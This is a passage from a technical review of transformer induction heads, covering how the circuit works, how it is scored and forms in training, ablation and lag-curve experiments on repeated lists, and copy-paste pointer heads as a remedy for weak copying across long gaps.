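# Induction heads and where they fail: next-token prediction on complex, non-linear and long-range sequences

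## How an induction head predicts the next token

An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. If the current word occurred earlier in the text, the head finds that occurrence and raises the probability of whatever came after it. In a story that has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021, and it is now one of the best-understood parts of a language model.

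The rule is simple enough that we can predict where it should fail. It gives no prediction on a sequence that never repeats, and a wrong one when a repeated token is followed by something different this time. Harder cases arise when the earlier occurrence is thousands of words back, when several earlier occurrences were followed by different tokens, or when the next token depends on a combination of earlier ones. Researchers have tested transformers on all these kinds of sequences, often with poor results. Determining whether the induction head causes these failures takes some knowledge of how the circuit works, because a large model contains many other mechanisms.

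### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in models of numerical data, numbers sorted into bins. After each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, or loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability is one half and 4.6 nats if it is one in a hundred.

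Each position in the sequence has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A standard layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

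An attention head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into shares of attention that add up to one. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share that position i gives to position j is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j)) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m)), with the sum over all m ≤ i.

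The head then averages the value vectors, weighted by these shares, and writes the result into the stream at position i.

### The circuit, step by step

In the sequence A B C D A, where the letters stand for any tokens, B follows the first A. Two heads in different layers together produce the prediction that B will also follow the second A.

The earlier of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before, regardless of the tokens, and copies that token's identity forward. At position 2, the stream already holds "this is B", and the head adds "preceded by A". Position 3 likewise holds "C, preceded by B".

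The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, A. It computes its keys from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 encodes "preceded by A". Only that key matches the query, so position 2 gets nearly all the attention. The value at position 2 encodes the token there, B, so the head's output at position 5 raises the logit of B.

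If B does come next, the same steps lead from B to C, then from C to D, so these heads can reproduce whole passages. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the head attends to the first token of the text and has no effect on the prediction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that introduced the circuit.

An induction head uses separate weights for matching and copying. The query and key weights determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights determine how it uses what it finds there. Matching doesn't depend on B's identity, and copying raises the probability of whichever token is there, so the rule works for any A and any B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. One operation can also change without the other. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage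 and colleagues, 2022) describes a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for matching on repeated random tokens but only 0.20 for copying. On a passage given in English, French and German, it attended to the next word's counterpart in another language and generally raised the probability of its translation. When a prediction is wrong, the head may have attended to the wrong place, or it may have attended to the right place and produced a bad output.

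The circuit needs two layers because the B and the second A have no information in common at the start, a point that Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. A head in the first layer can compare only the two tokens themselves, and nothing about B reveals that A stood before it. A model with a single layer therefore falls back on fixed associations from training, such as a higher probability for "mind" after "in" when "keep" came earlier. (Theorists later proved that one layer can do the job only with an exponentially wider model.)

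Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position. This supplies the missing information without a second layer. One-layer models with this change learned from context in a way that ordinary one-layer models never did.

### The induction score

To find induction heads, researchers draw a sequence of n tokens at random, repeat it once, and record where each head attends during the second copy. They use random tokens because general knowledge of language doesn't help predict them. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mr" merely because it has learned what tends to follow "Mr", which makes induction heads harder to identify.

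The token at position i in the second copy first occurred at position i − n, so the token that followed it is at i − n + 1. The induction score of a head is its average attention to that spot:

score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n + 1), with the sum over i = n + 1, …, 2n.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use this formula with n = 50 and call the result the prefix-matching score, which is its other common name. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, use 128-token sequences, put the chance level at about 0.008, and count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) applied the same cut-off to three models that write code and found only 15 induction heads out of 336, 13 out of 384 and 20 out of 784.

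The score measures only the match, but Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. The two properties rose and fell together in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, though the translation head shows that they don't always do so.

### Counting what followed

So far A has had one earlier occurrence. Suppose it has four, and B followed three times and C once. All four keys match equally well, so the head splits its attention into quarters, and its output is three parts B to one part C. In effect it has estimated the probability of each next token from the pairs of adjacent tokens, or bigrams, in the context so far:

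estimated probability of b after a = (number of times b followed a) / (number of times anything followed a).

Counting of this kind is the best that any predictor can do on a Markov chain of order 1. In a chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols, so a chain of order 1 is just a table of the probabilities of each next symbol given the current one. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Aoyama and colleagues, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on such chains, with two to eight distinct symbols, and kept changing the table so that memorising it was useless. The models first predicted all symbols equally, then used how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence. Finally they reached optimal predictions by using bigram counts, with induction heads that attended to every earlier continuation of the current symbol. On chains of order 2 or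 more, the same head lacks information about earlier symbols that it needs for optimal predictions, however long the context.

### How researchers found the heads, and how they form

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in models with only two attention layers and no MLPs, which were small enough to analyse weight by weight. In a follow-up, Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers, with up to 13 billion parameters, during training. They studied in-context learning, in which a model uses material in the prompt to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

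This gap stayed below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then barely changed. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the increase in the gap was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Coincidence in time is weak evidence of causation, so Olsson and colleagues also used ablation, which disables a component to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. They instead removed only the head's contribution to the model's output and left the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. Removing a previous-token head this way would appear to do almost no damage, because its only role in the circuit is to steer a later head's attention. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads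 removed nearly all in-context learning. The evidence was weaker for models with MLPs, and they had no ablations for the largest models. How much in-context learning depends on these heads in large models is still disputed.

Ablation results are hard to interpret without good controls. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (May 2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and found that the models' accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences fell to zero or close to it, as the two-step account predicts. But the accuracy had been only 1 to 5 percent before the removal, and in one of the models, OLMoE, removing the same number of random heads also eliminated most of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out another limit: ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model depends on it, but not whether the head's formation produced the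 ability.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the timing much less mysterious. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per update of the weights) and context lengths C, and fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads emerge:

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

The formula omits the number of parameters because it made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion. For Fittschen and colleagues' models, trained on 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 39 million tokens. They formed between 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models, where it predicts about 0.4 billion tokens and the observed figure was one to three billion. Those models have a longer context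 than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate increased for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may account for some of the delay.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Heads failed to form when either value was too low, and reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency. When one token in ten was such a recurrence, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 percent.

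Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached a similar conclusion from real training data. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to the heads in models of 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models after removing or repeating the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total. The heads formed later when these samples were removed and earlier when they were repeated, while removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. The influential samples were full of literal repetition, such as LaTeX, XML and junk text that repeated one short string. Samples from any stage of training worked about equally well, so the sudden jump seems to come at the end of a steady build-up.

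A longer context can make induction heads form earlier or later in training, depending on the training data. In natural text, they form earlier because each update contains more tokens and more repeats. Muşat and colleagues studied a bare recall task, in which the model sees a list of item-label pairs and a question about one of them. There, the time until the head emerged grew with the square of the context length, because more pairs made the right one harder to find.

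The two component heads form together. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer model trained on a simplified matching task developed both just as its loss fell, while one-layer models failed the task. The heads' position in the network is largely accidental. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same starting weights, with different data order, embeddings and tokenizers, and the three runs had no induction head in common. Position can also depend on where earlier heads formed. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a model that gained depth by duplicating its own layers, and most of its strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong at an early stage.

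### Real heads are messier than the diagram

The best measure of how far a trained circuit departs from the ideal one comes from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The Redwood team replaced the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of each head's benefit remained. The previous-token head kept 99 percent of its benefit when it attended only to the preceding token. The induction head kept about 65 percent when it attended only to exact one-token matches. Adding matches on the last two tokens, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10 points.

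So the textbook rule covers about two thirds of what those induction heads did, and part of the rest is sensitivity to longer context. Elhage and colleagues had seen signs of this too, noting in a correction to their paper that two of their induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This weakens any argument that induction heads cannot do a task because it needs two tokens of context.

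Some models produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence that an earlier head retrieves the position of the previous A, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. MLPs can also contribute. In Fittschen and colleagues' model, the previous-token head relied on a constant signal from the first layer's MLP. Zeroing that MLP's output cut the head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03, and replacing the output with its average restored the attention completely.

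The same study also gives good evidence that the simple account is essentially correct. Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialised model, using a few statistics measured on random tokens and no knowledge of language. After 30 million words of training, that model predicted text as well as one whose internal layers had all been copied from a model already trained on 100 million words of English.

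### When the rule gives the right answer

Copying what followed the last time is correct under five conditions.

1. An earlier match exists. Without one there is nothing to copy, and a series of measurements may come close to an old value again and again without ever repeating it.

2. The head can reach the match. In the ideal circuit distance makes no difference, since the key at B records which token came before and not where B stands. In practice context windows end, some heads attend only within a fixed span, and many models mix position into their queries and keys. Every extra token also competes for attention. By the formula for a(i, j), a match that outscores each other token by 8 gets 86 percent of the attention among 500 tokens and 3 percent among 100,000.

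3. The match is unambiguous. If the current token has had several successors, the head returns a blend of them. That is ideal for a Markov chain of order 1 and useless when only one of the successors is right.

4. One token of context is enough. After A B C … D B E … A B, the last token has led once to C and once to E, and only the A before it settles the matter. A head that also matches on the second-last token can cope with this, but not with a clue at an unknown distance or an answer that takes several lookups in a row.

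5. The past continuation still holds. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". As induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting that "Potter".

The phrase "non-linear temporal sequence" has no settled meaning in research on transformers, but these conditions suggest a workable one. For an induction head, a sequence is non-linear wherever the next item is not the one that followed the last match. This is broader than the mathematical sense because it covers both a chaotic time series, which comes from non-linear equations, and a list in which one word has ten different successors. A sequence is distant where copying would give the right answer but the match lies far back.

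## Recalling what followed one repeated word in a 500-word list

A long list with a single repeated word is close to ideal for an induction head. The word occurs only once before, so the match is unambiguous, and one token of context is enough to find it. An ideal head would put nearly all its attention on the word that followed the first occurrence. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Indiana University on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested both the base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, also trained to follow requests.

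The prompt was 500 common English words in random order, each a single token, followed by a repeat of the word at index 250, counting from zero. It contained no instruction. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each listed word as the next token. A word's lag is its position relative to the first occurrence of the repeated word, so that occurrence is at lag 0, the word just after it is at lag +1, and the word just before it is at lag −1. Word meanings would distort the result from any single list, because "sky" is likely after "blue" wherever the two appear. The researchers therefore shuffled the words 5,000 times and averaged the probabilities at each lag. The first occurrence was always 250 tokens before the repeat, so the experiment doesn't measure how copying changes with distance.

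### The lag curve in people and in transformers

The method comes from research on human memory. In free recall, people study a list and then name its words in any order. For each lag, psychologists compute a ratio, which *Lost in the Middle* (2025) also uses for language models:

conditional response probability at lag t = (transitions made at lag t) / (transitions possible at lag t).

A transition is possible if the word at that lag exists and the person hasn't recalled it yet. The human curve is highest at a lag of +1, then −1, then +2 and −2, and falls off gradually on both sides. Psychologists call this pattern temporal contiguity. People also recall the first words of a list (primacy) and the last ones (recency) better than those in the middle.

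Lohnas (2024), in *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*, fitted a model of memory to data from 30 people who had studied ten-word lists. In free recall, the ratio at lag −1 was 0.250. When the same people had to keep to the original order, which is serial recall, it dropped to 0.133. In Lohnas's model, each word updates a slowly changing mental context:

new context = ρ · old context + β · input from the new word,

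where ρ and β set how much of the old context survives and how much the new word adds. Recalling a word brings back the context in which it stood. That context resembles those of the neighbours on both sides, so all of them become more likely. The word's own input is present only in the contexts that come after it, which explains the preference for moving forward.

An ideal induction head has no such spread, so its curve should be a single spike at +1. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, reports something close to this in small GPT-2 models trained from scratch. In the heads with the strongest contiguity, attention decayed over the words after the match with a time constant of mostly two to four tokens, and there was no gradual decline on the backward side. The models' predictions favored serial recall. The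 probability at +1 rose about tenfold after roughly 1,000 training steps, and ablating the induction heads, about 5 percent of all heads, eliminated the rise. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

Mistry and colleagues also varied how strongly the model marks each token's position. The induction heads had no bias towards recent tokens without position markings, and the strongest bias when the markings were twice their normal strength. The models predicted ordinary text equally well at every setting, so training on text leaves much freedom in how a small model weighs old and recent tokens.

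Only the shapes of the human and model curves are comparable. The human ratio covers words that someone recalled from the list. A language model divides its probability among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them not on the list, so a value of 0.25 for a person can't be compared directly with 0.004 for a model.

### What the eight models predicted

Five of the eight models that Bajaj and colleagues tested had a clear peak at lag +1: both versions of Qwen and Gemma, and instruction-tuned Mistral. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, which means it favoured repeating the same word. Both versions of Llama had an almost flat curve with a slight rise at +1. At other lags the curves were flat, apart from a small recency effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

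The peaks vary greatly in height. A uniform guess over the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.002. Base Gemma gave the word at +1 a probability of 0.071, about 36 times as much. The other base models all gave it less than the uniform guess, with 0.0017 for Qwen, 0.0010 for Llama and 0.0006 for Mistral. Qwen's 0.0017 is still a peak because the other words on its list got even less. Much of the probability went to tokens that weren't on the list.

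Instruction tuning raised Mistral's probability at +1 about seventyfold, to 0.043, but its average induction score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50. Base Mistral had the highest average score of the eight models and the lowest probability at +1, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model will predict on this task.

The scores are surprisingly high. The eight averages over all heads range from 0.26 to 0.54, whereas fewer than one head in twenty scored above 0.3 in the code models described earlier. Under the paper's formula, the average head in Mistral would place half its attention on one token out of more than a thousand. The scores are probably on some other scale, though the ranking of heads may still be correct.

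Another kind of attention head could plausibly explain base Mistral's peak at lag 0. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) describes "self-finding heads" in three other models. These heads attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. If such a head copies what it attends to, the model repeats that token. Nobody has checked whether such heads cause the peak in Mistral.

### Removing the heads

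To test whether induction heads produce the peak, Bajaj and colleagues ranked the heads by induction score and disabled them from the top down. As a control, they disabled random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability at lag +1, which would be 0.002 under a uniform guess over the list.

| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
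|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.00102 | 0.00092 | 0.00934 |
| Mistral, base | 0.00061 | 0.00012 | 0.00085 |
| Qwen, base | 0.00121 | 0.00034 | 0.00274 |
| Gemma, base | 0.06764 | 0.00206 | 0.00478 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.00065 | 0.00060 | 0.00167 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.04300 | 0.01424 | 0.06869 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.00417 | 0.00018 | 0.00589 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.00354 | 0.00157 | 0.01436 |

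Instruction-tuned Qwen's probability at +1 fell from twice the uniform guess to less than a tenth of it. Instruction-tuned Mistral's fell by two thirds but was still seven times the uniform guess, so something beyond those 100 heads also favours the next word. Llama had almost no peak at +1 to begin with.

A hundred heads is between 10 and 15 percent of the heads in these models, and damage on that scale can have side effects. If every word on the list had a probability of 0.00018, their probabilities would total only 9 percent. Part of the drop in Qwen may therefore be a general loss of probability across the list. The curves still support the narrower explanation, because the peak shrank relative to the words around it and in some models nearly disappeared.

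The effect also depends on heads throughout the network. Removing induction heads from only the upper or the lower half of the layers did less harm than removing the same number from all layers. Making the heads attend evenly across the sequence, instead of removing them, gave a similar but weaker result.

Removing random heads raised the probability at +1 in seven of the eight models, including a ninefold increase in base Llama. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that heads in competing circuits oppose or dilute the prediction of the next word in the list, and that removing them lets the induction heads dominate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found similar opposition in GPT-2 small, where some heads lower the score of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. Dilution wouldn't require specialized heads, since any head that promotes ordinary English works against copying a random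 list. Distinguishing opposition from dilution would require testing individual heads, which the random ablations don't do.

Base Gemma is the exception, because removing 100 random heads cut its peak from 0.071 to 0.005, nearly as far as removing 100 induction heads did. The difference is much clearer when 30 heads are removed. The probability was then 0.002 without the induction heads and 0.022 without the random ones. Larger ablations add little, because most of the base models' values at 150 and 200 heads repeat exactly at 250 and 300.

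### Whether a low probability is a mistake

The prompt has no correct continuation. The list was random, and the researchers never chose a word to follow the repeat, so a low probability at +1 can't count as an error in the usual sense. A better question is what an ideal predictor would do. Suppose that it gives a probability w to the possibility that the list has started again from the repeated word, and otherwise treats the next word as a random draw from the 500. Then

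P(+1) = w + (1 − w)/500.

One repeat after 500 different words is weak evidence that the list has started again, since a single random draw would also produce a repeat. With w at 1 percent, the formula gives 0.012. Base Gemma's 0.071 corresponds to a w of about 7 percent, instruction-tuned Mistral's 0.043 to 4 percent, and instruction-tuned Qwen's 0.0042 to 0.2 percent. All of these values are defensible. Probabilities below 0.002 don't fit the formula, because those models also assign some probability to words that aren't on the list, which is reasonable too.

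Ordinary text gives a rough idea of how often copying predicts the next token correctly. Aoyama and colleagues measured this as reliability, or how often a repeated token has the same successor as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four tokens are repeats, and two of them (the second A and the second E) have the same successor as before, so the reliability is one half. They estimate that induction heads need a reliability of about 0.1 to 0.15 to form on natural text. Since the heads do form on such text, its reliability must be at least that high. A model that applied the same rate to the shuffled list would give the word at +1 more than 10 percent, but all eight models gave it less. It makes sense for the rate to be lower on the list, because much of the repetition in real text comes from names and set phrases, and a shuffled list has neither.

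If weak evidence explains the low values, stronger evidence should raise them. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this on that year's LLaMA models in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. They repeated two adjacent tokens in a series of random-token sentences, changing all the other tokens each time. The probability of the second fixed token after the first rose from near zero to about 0.4 within several repetitions. When they repeated a whole random sentence ten times, its tokens reached a probability close to one. Similarly, in English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again.

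Bajaj and colleagues provide the most direct evidence themselves, in a second task. They gave the models ten lists, each containing 14 different capital letters drawn from a set of 25. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to reproduce the tenth. They measured how often a model that had recalled one letter then gave the letter that came next in the list. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn the task reliably. Instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.98 and instruction-tuned Qwen 0.97.

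Llama therefore has no general difficulty finding what came next. It scored 0.98 when nine examples showed lists being copied, and assigned the next word a probability of 0.00065 when nothing showed this. The two numbers measure different things and the lists differ in length, but a gap this wide is hard to explain if the examples don't matter.

The letter task also requires more than the textbook rule. A given letter appears in about five of the nine earlier lists, twice in each because the list is copied. A head that matched only the current letter would match about ten old occurrences besides the right one, most of them followed by the wrong letter. The models must have somehow narrowed the search to the last list.

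Induction heads still mattered for the result. Removing 50 of them lowered instruction-tuned Llama's score to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads. Instruction-tuned Qwen dropped to zero, while the random removal left it at 1.00. The results for the base models were less clear. Base Llama scored slightly lower with 25 random heads removed (0.46) than with 25 induction heads removed (0.54), and the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. At 100 heads, random removal also brought instruction-tuned Qwen to zero, so the comparison is informative only for moderate numbers of heads.

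### Several occurrences of the same word

With one repeat in the middle of the list, the experiment can't show whether early or late material affects a model's predictions more. In a companion study, *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) placed the same token at several fixed positions. They put ten random tokens after each occurrence and ended the prompt with the repeated token. The number of earlier occurrences ranged from 3 to 40, and they averaged the results across 5,000 prompts for each setting. They tested the four instruction-tuned transformers and three models with a different design.

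All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated word. An ideal induction head would treat all occurrences of the word alike, but the models favoured different ones. Mistral favoured the latest, and Falcon-Mamba favoured those at the beginning of the prompt. Gemma favoured those in the middle when there were few occurrences and those at the end when there were many.

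The number of occurrences also mattered. If a head divides its attention evenly among the occurrences, going from 3 to 40 should cut the probability of each successor about thirteenfold. Mistral's fell by roughly that much, from around 0.05 to a few thousandths. Gemma's fell several hundredfold, from around 0.1 to between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Gemma's lower probabilities fit the evidence better, because a token that has had a new successor at nearly all of its 40 occurrences will probably have another new one next. The longer prompts also had more tokens to attend to, which may account for some of the fall.

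In a second experiment, each prompt contained five short episodes separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode consisted of a unique cue, a token shared by all five episodes, and a unique target. The prompt ended with one of the cues and the shared token, so only the cue could identify the right episode. The four transformers gave the highest probability to the correct target in most positions, with smaller peaks at the other targets. Mistral gave the correct target a probability of around 0.1 and Qwen a few hundredths. Both values are higher than the same models gave to the next word after a single repeat, even though most of the episodes were further back, because two repeated tokens in a row are better evidence that a passage is recurring.

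In the detailed results of *Beyond Semantics*, Llama, Mistral and Qwen generally did best on episodes near the end of the prompt and worse on earlier ones. This is closer to a simple recency effect than to the pattern in the paper's abstract, which describes retrieval as weakest in the middle of the prompt. Work on long documents calls that pattern "lost in the middle".

The ablations in this study are weaker evidence than those on the 500-word list. Removing induction heads lowered the average probability at +1 more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, but most differences were tiny. With 100 induction heads removed, Mistral's average fell by 0.00006, while its peaks remained at several thousandths. Llama's average fell the most, by 0.0002 from about 0.001. In the episode experiment, removing induction heads often spread the probability over all five targets, which suggests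 that these heads help the model use the cue as well as the last token. Removing 50 or 100 random heads sometimes had a similar effect.

### The same bias without induction heads

The other three models were Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma. The first two are state-space models, which have no attention heads. They compress the preceding tokens into a fixed-size state and update it with each new token. Both gave extra probability to the tokens at +1, and both favored particular positions. RecurrentGemma is a less useful comparison because some of its layers use attention over the last 2,048 tokens, enough to cover all of these prompts.

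A state-space model's position bias must have some other source. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) attributes recency to the running state, in which older material decays exponentially, and primacy to a set of channels (dimensions of the model's internal vectors) that specialise in early tokens. Recall from the middle of the prompt was poor when every fact used the same verb, such as "likes", and improved when the verbs varied.

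*Beyond Semantics* also reports channel ablations. Removing the 5 percent of channels that contributed most to the +1 prediction cut that prediction by 98 percent in Mamba and 93 percent in Falcon-Mamba, against 6 and 11 percent for random channels. Some of this contrast follows from the method, since the researchers chose the channels by their influence on the same probability they then measured, whereas an induction score comes from a separate test. The experiment does show that a small part of a state-space model can account for most of the effect, and that neither a preference for the next word nor a bias towards one end of the context is enough to identify an induction head.

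## Copying a random sequence across a growing gap

A single repeated word is weak evidence that a list has started again, so a low probability for the next word on the list may be a sound prediction. After a longer repeat, a low probability is no longer justified. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, drew a sequence of L random tokens, repeated it once, and measured the loss on the second half. Each token in the second half matches the one L positions back, so the gap grows with L.

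Godey and Artzi of Cornell University trained their own models. Each had 1.7 billion parameters, 24 layers of 32 attention heads and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They trained each model on up to 200 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. One model used full attention in every layer, another used a sliding window, which limits each head to the last 256 tokens, and a hybrid mixed the two kinds of layer.

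### Worse than a uniform guess

Almost all of the second half is predictable. Its first token is unpredictable, and the next is uncertain because a random draw sometimes repeats an earlier token by chance, about 2 percent of the time with 1,024 tokens in the first half. Two earlier tokens in their original order are far less likely to be a coincidence, so an ideal predictor can predict every later token with near certainty. The uncertain start adds only about 0.02 nats to the average loss. Some tokens also repeat by chance within the first half, which makes a few one-token matches ambiguous, but matching on the last two tokens resolves nearly all of them.

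The ordinary models got worse as the gap grew. At a total length of 2,048 (half the training length, with a gap of 1,024), the full-attention model had an average loss of 13.8 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in a million. A uniform guess over the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens gives it about 20 in a million, for a loss of ln 49,152 = 10.8 nats. To do worse than a uniform guess, a model must concentrate its probability on wrong tokens.

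The model's wrong predictions are most likely to be tokens that are common in English. Suppose that token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. A model that predicted tokens using only these frequencies would have a loss of about 12.2 nats on uniformly random tokens, because most of them are rare in real text. A model that also favored grammatical English would have an even higher loss. So 13.8 nats is roughly what we would expect from a model that has stopped copying and predicts the random tokens as if they were ordinary English. The loss on the first half, where there is nothing to copy, would be a fairer baseline than the loss from guessing uniformly.

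### The output layer as a bottleneck

Godey and Artzi trace the difficulty to the last layer of the model. This layer multiplies a hidden vector h, with D numbers, by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models D is 2,048, so V is 24 times as large. During training, an error signal travels in the opposite direction. Its starting point is the gradient g, a list of V numbers that give the change in loss for a small change in each logit. The rest of the network receives only D numbers:

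logits = W h, signal to the rest of the network = Wᵀ g.

Any part of g that is perpendicular to the columns of W disappears on the way. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this part in five families of language models and found that its length was 95 to 99 percent of the length of g. Because perpendicular parts combine by Pythagoras's theorem, the surviving part has between √(1 − 0.99²) = 14 percent and √(1 − 0.95²) = 31 percent of the original length, not 1 to 5 percent. This agrees with their separate finding that the cosine between the surviving signal and the full one was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. A random matrix with the shape of the 1.7-billion-parameter models' output layer would lose 98 percent by the same measure.

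Godey and Artzi prove that a model with only two hidden dimensions could give any chosen token a probability as close to one as desired, however large the vocabulary, so the output layer doesn't stop a model from expressing a copy. They claim that copying is hard to learn because too little of the training signal reaches the layers that would have to learn it. Such a weakness would hurt next-token prediction, because about 60 percent of the tokens in their training text have already appeared in the preceding context.

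### A pointer that copies directly

Their remedy is a second output, which they call a copy-paste head. It compares the final hidden vector at the current position with those at all earlier positions and turns the results into shares, using the same formula as an attention head. The probability that this pointer gives to a token is the total share of the positions that hold it. The model then mixes the two outputs:

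P(token) = (1 − λ) · P(token from the output layer) + λ · P(token from the pointer).

The ordinary output layer sets most of λ through the probability it gives to a special copy marker. The pointer can lower λ by putting some of its weight on an empty slot when nothing in the context is worth copying. The model learns all its parameters through ordinary next-token training, without labels for when to copy.

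The pointer performs the matching and copying step of an induction head outside the attention layers, but it still needs something like a previous-token head below it. After A B C D A, the pointer must select the position of B, which it can do only if the hidden vector at B records that A came before.

With the pointer, the full-attention and hybrid models predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. They also had fewer induction heads. At a total length of 128 tokens, 4 heads scored above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. A model with fewer induction heads can therefore be much better at copying if another component does the copying. The models with pointers also learned ordinary text faster. The full-attention version reached its ordinary counterpart's final loss 1.25 times as fast, and the sliding-window version twice as fast.

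### Does the bottleneck cause the poor copying?

The pointer's success alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis, since adding a copying device should improve copying regardless of what caused the failure. Godey and Artzi offer three further tests, all on versions of a much smaller model whose standard form has 135 million parameters.

The simplest task uses a language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. The next token always equals the current one, so the task needs no induction head and involves no gap. Godey and Artzi kept the hidden width at 576 and varied the vocabulary from 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. Ordinary models failed as the vocabulary grew, with 34 percent accuracy at the largest size, while models with the pointer solved every version.

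Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, had already given another explanation for such failures. A sequence that repeats one symbol 64 times contains 64 predictions but only one independent example. With the largest vocabulary in the March version of the task, each symbol had only about five sequences, despite occurring roughly 300 times. Murugan trained a tiny model to map each symbol to a fixed partner, holding the number of predictions constant. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with sequences of length 1 and 27 percent with sequences of length 64. The pointer's success is also consistent with this explanation. Every earlier position holds the right answer, so the pointer is correct wherever it points and doesn't need to learn anything about individual symbols.

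In a second test, Godey and Artzi kept the pointer but blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the network. On ordinary text, the full pointer had lowered the loss by 0.031 nats, and the blocked version lowered it by only 0.008. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the training signal that the pointer sends to the layers below. But those layers must learn to produce vectors that the pointer can match, so they would need its signal even if the output layer lost nothing.

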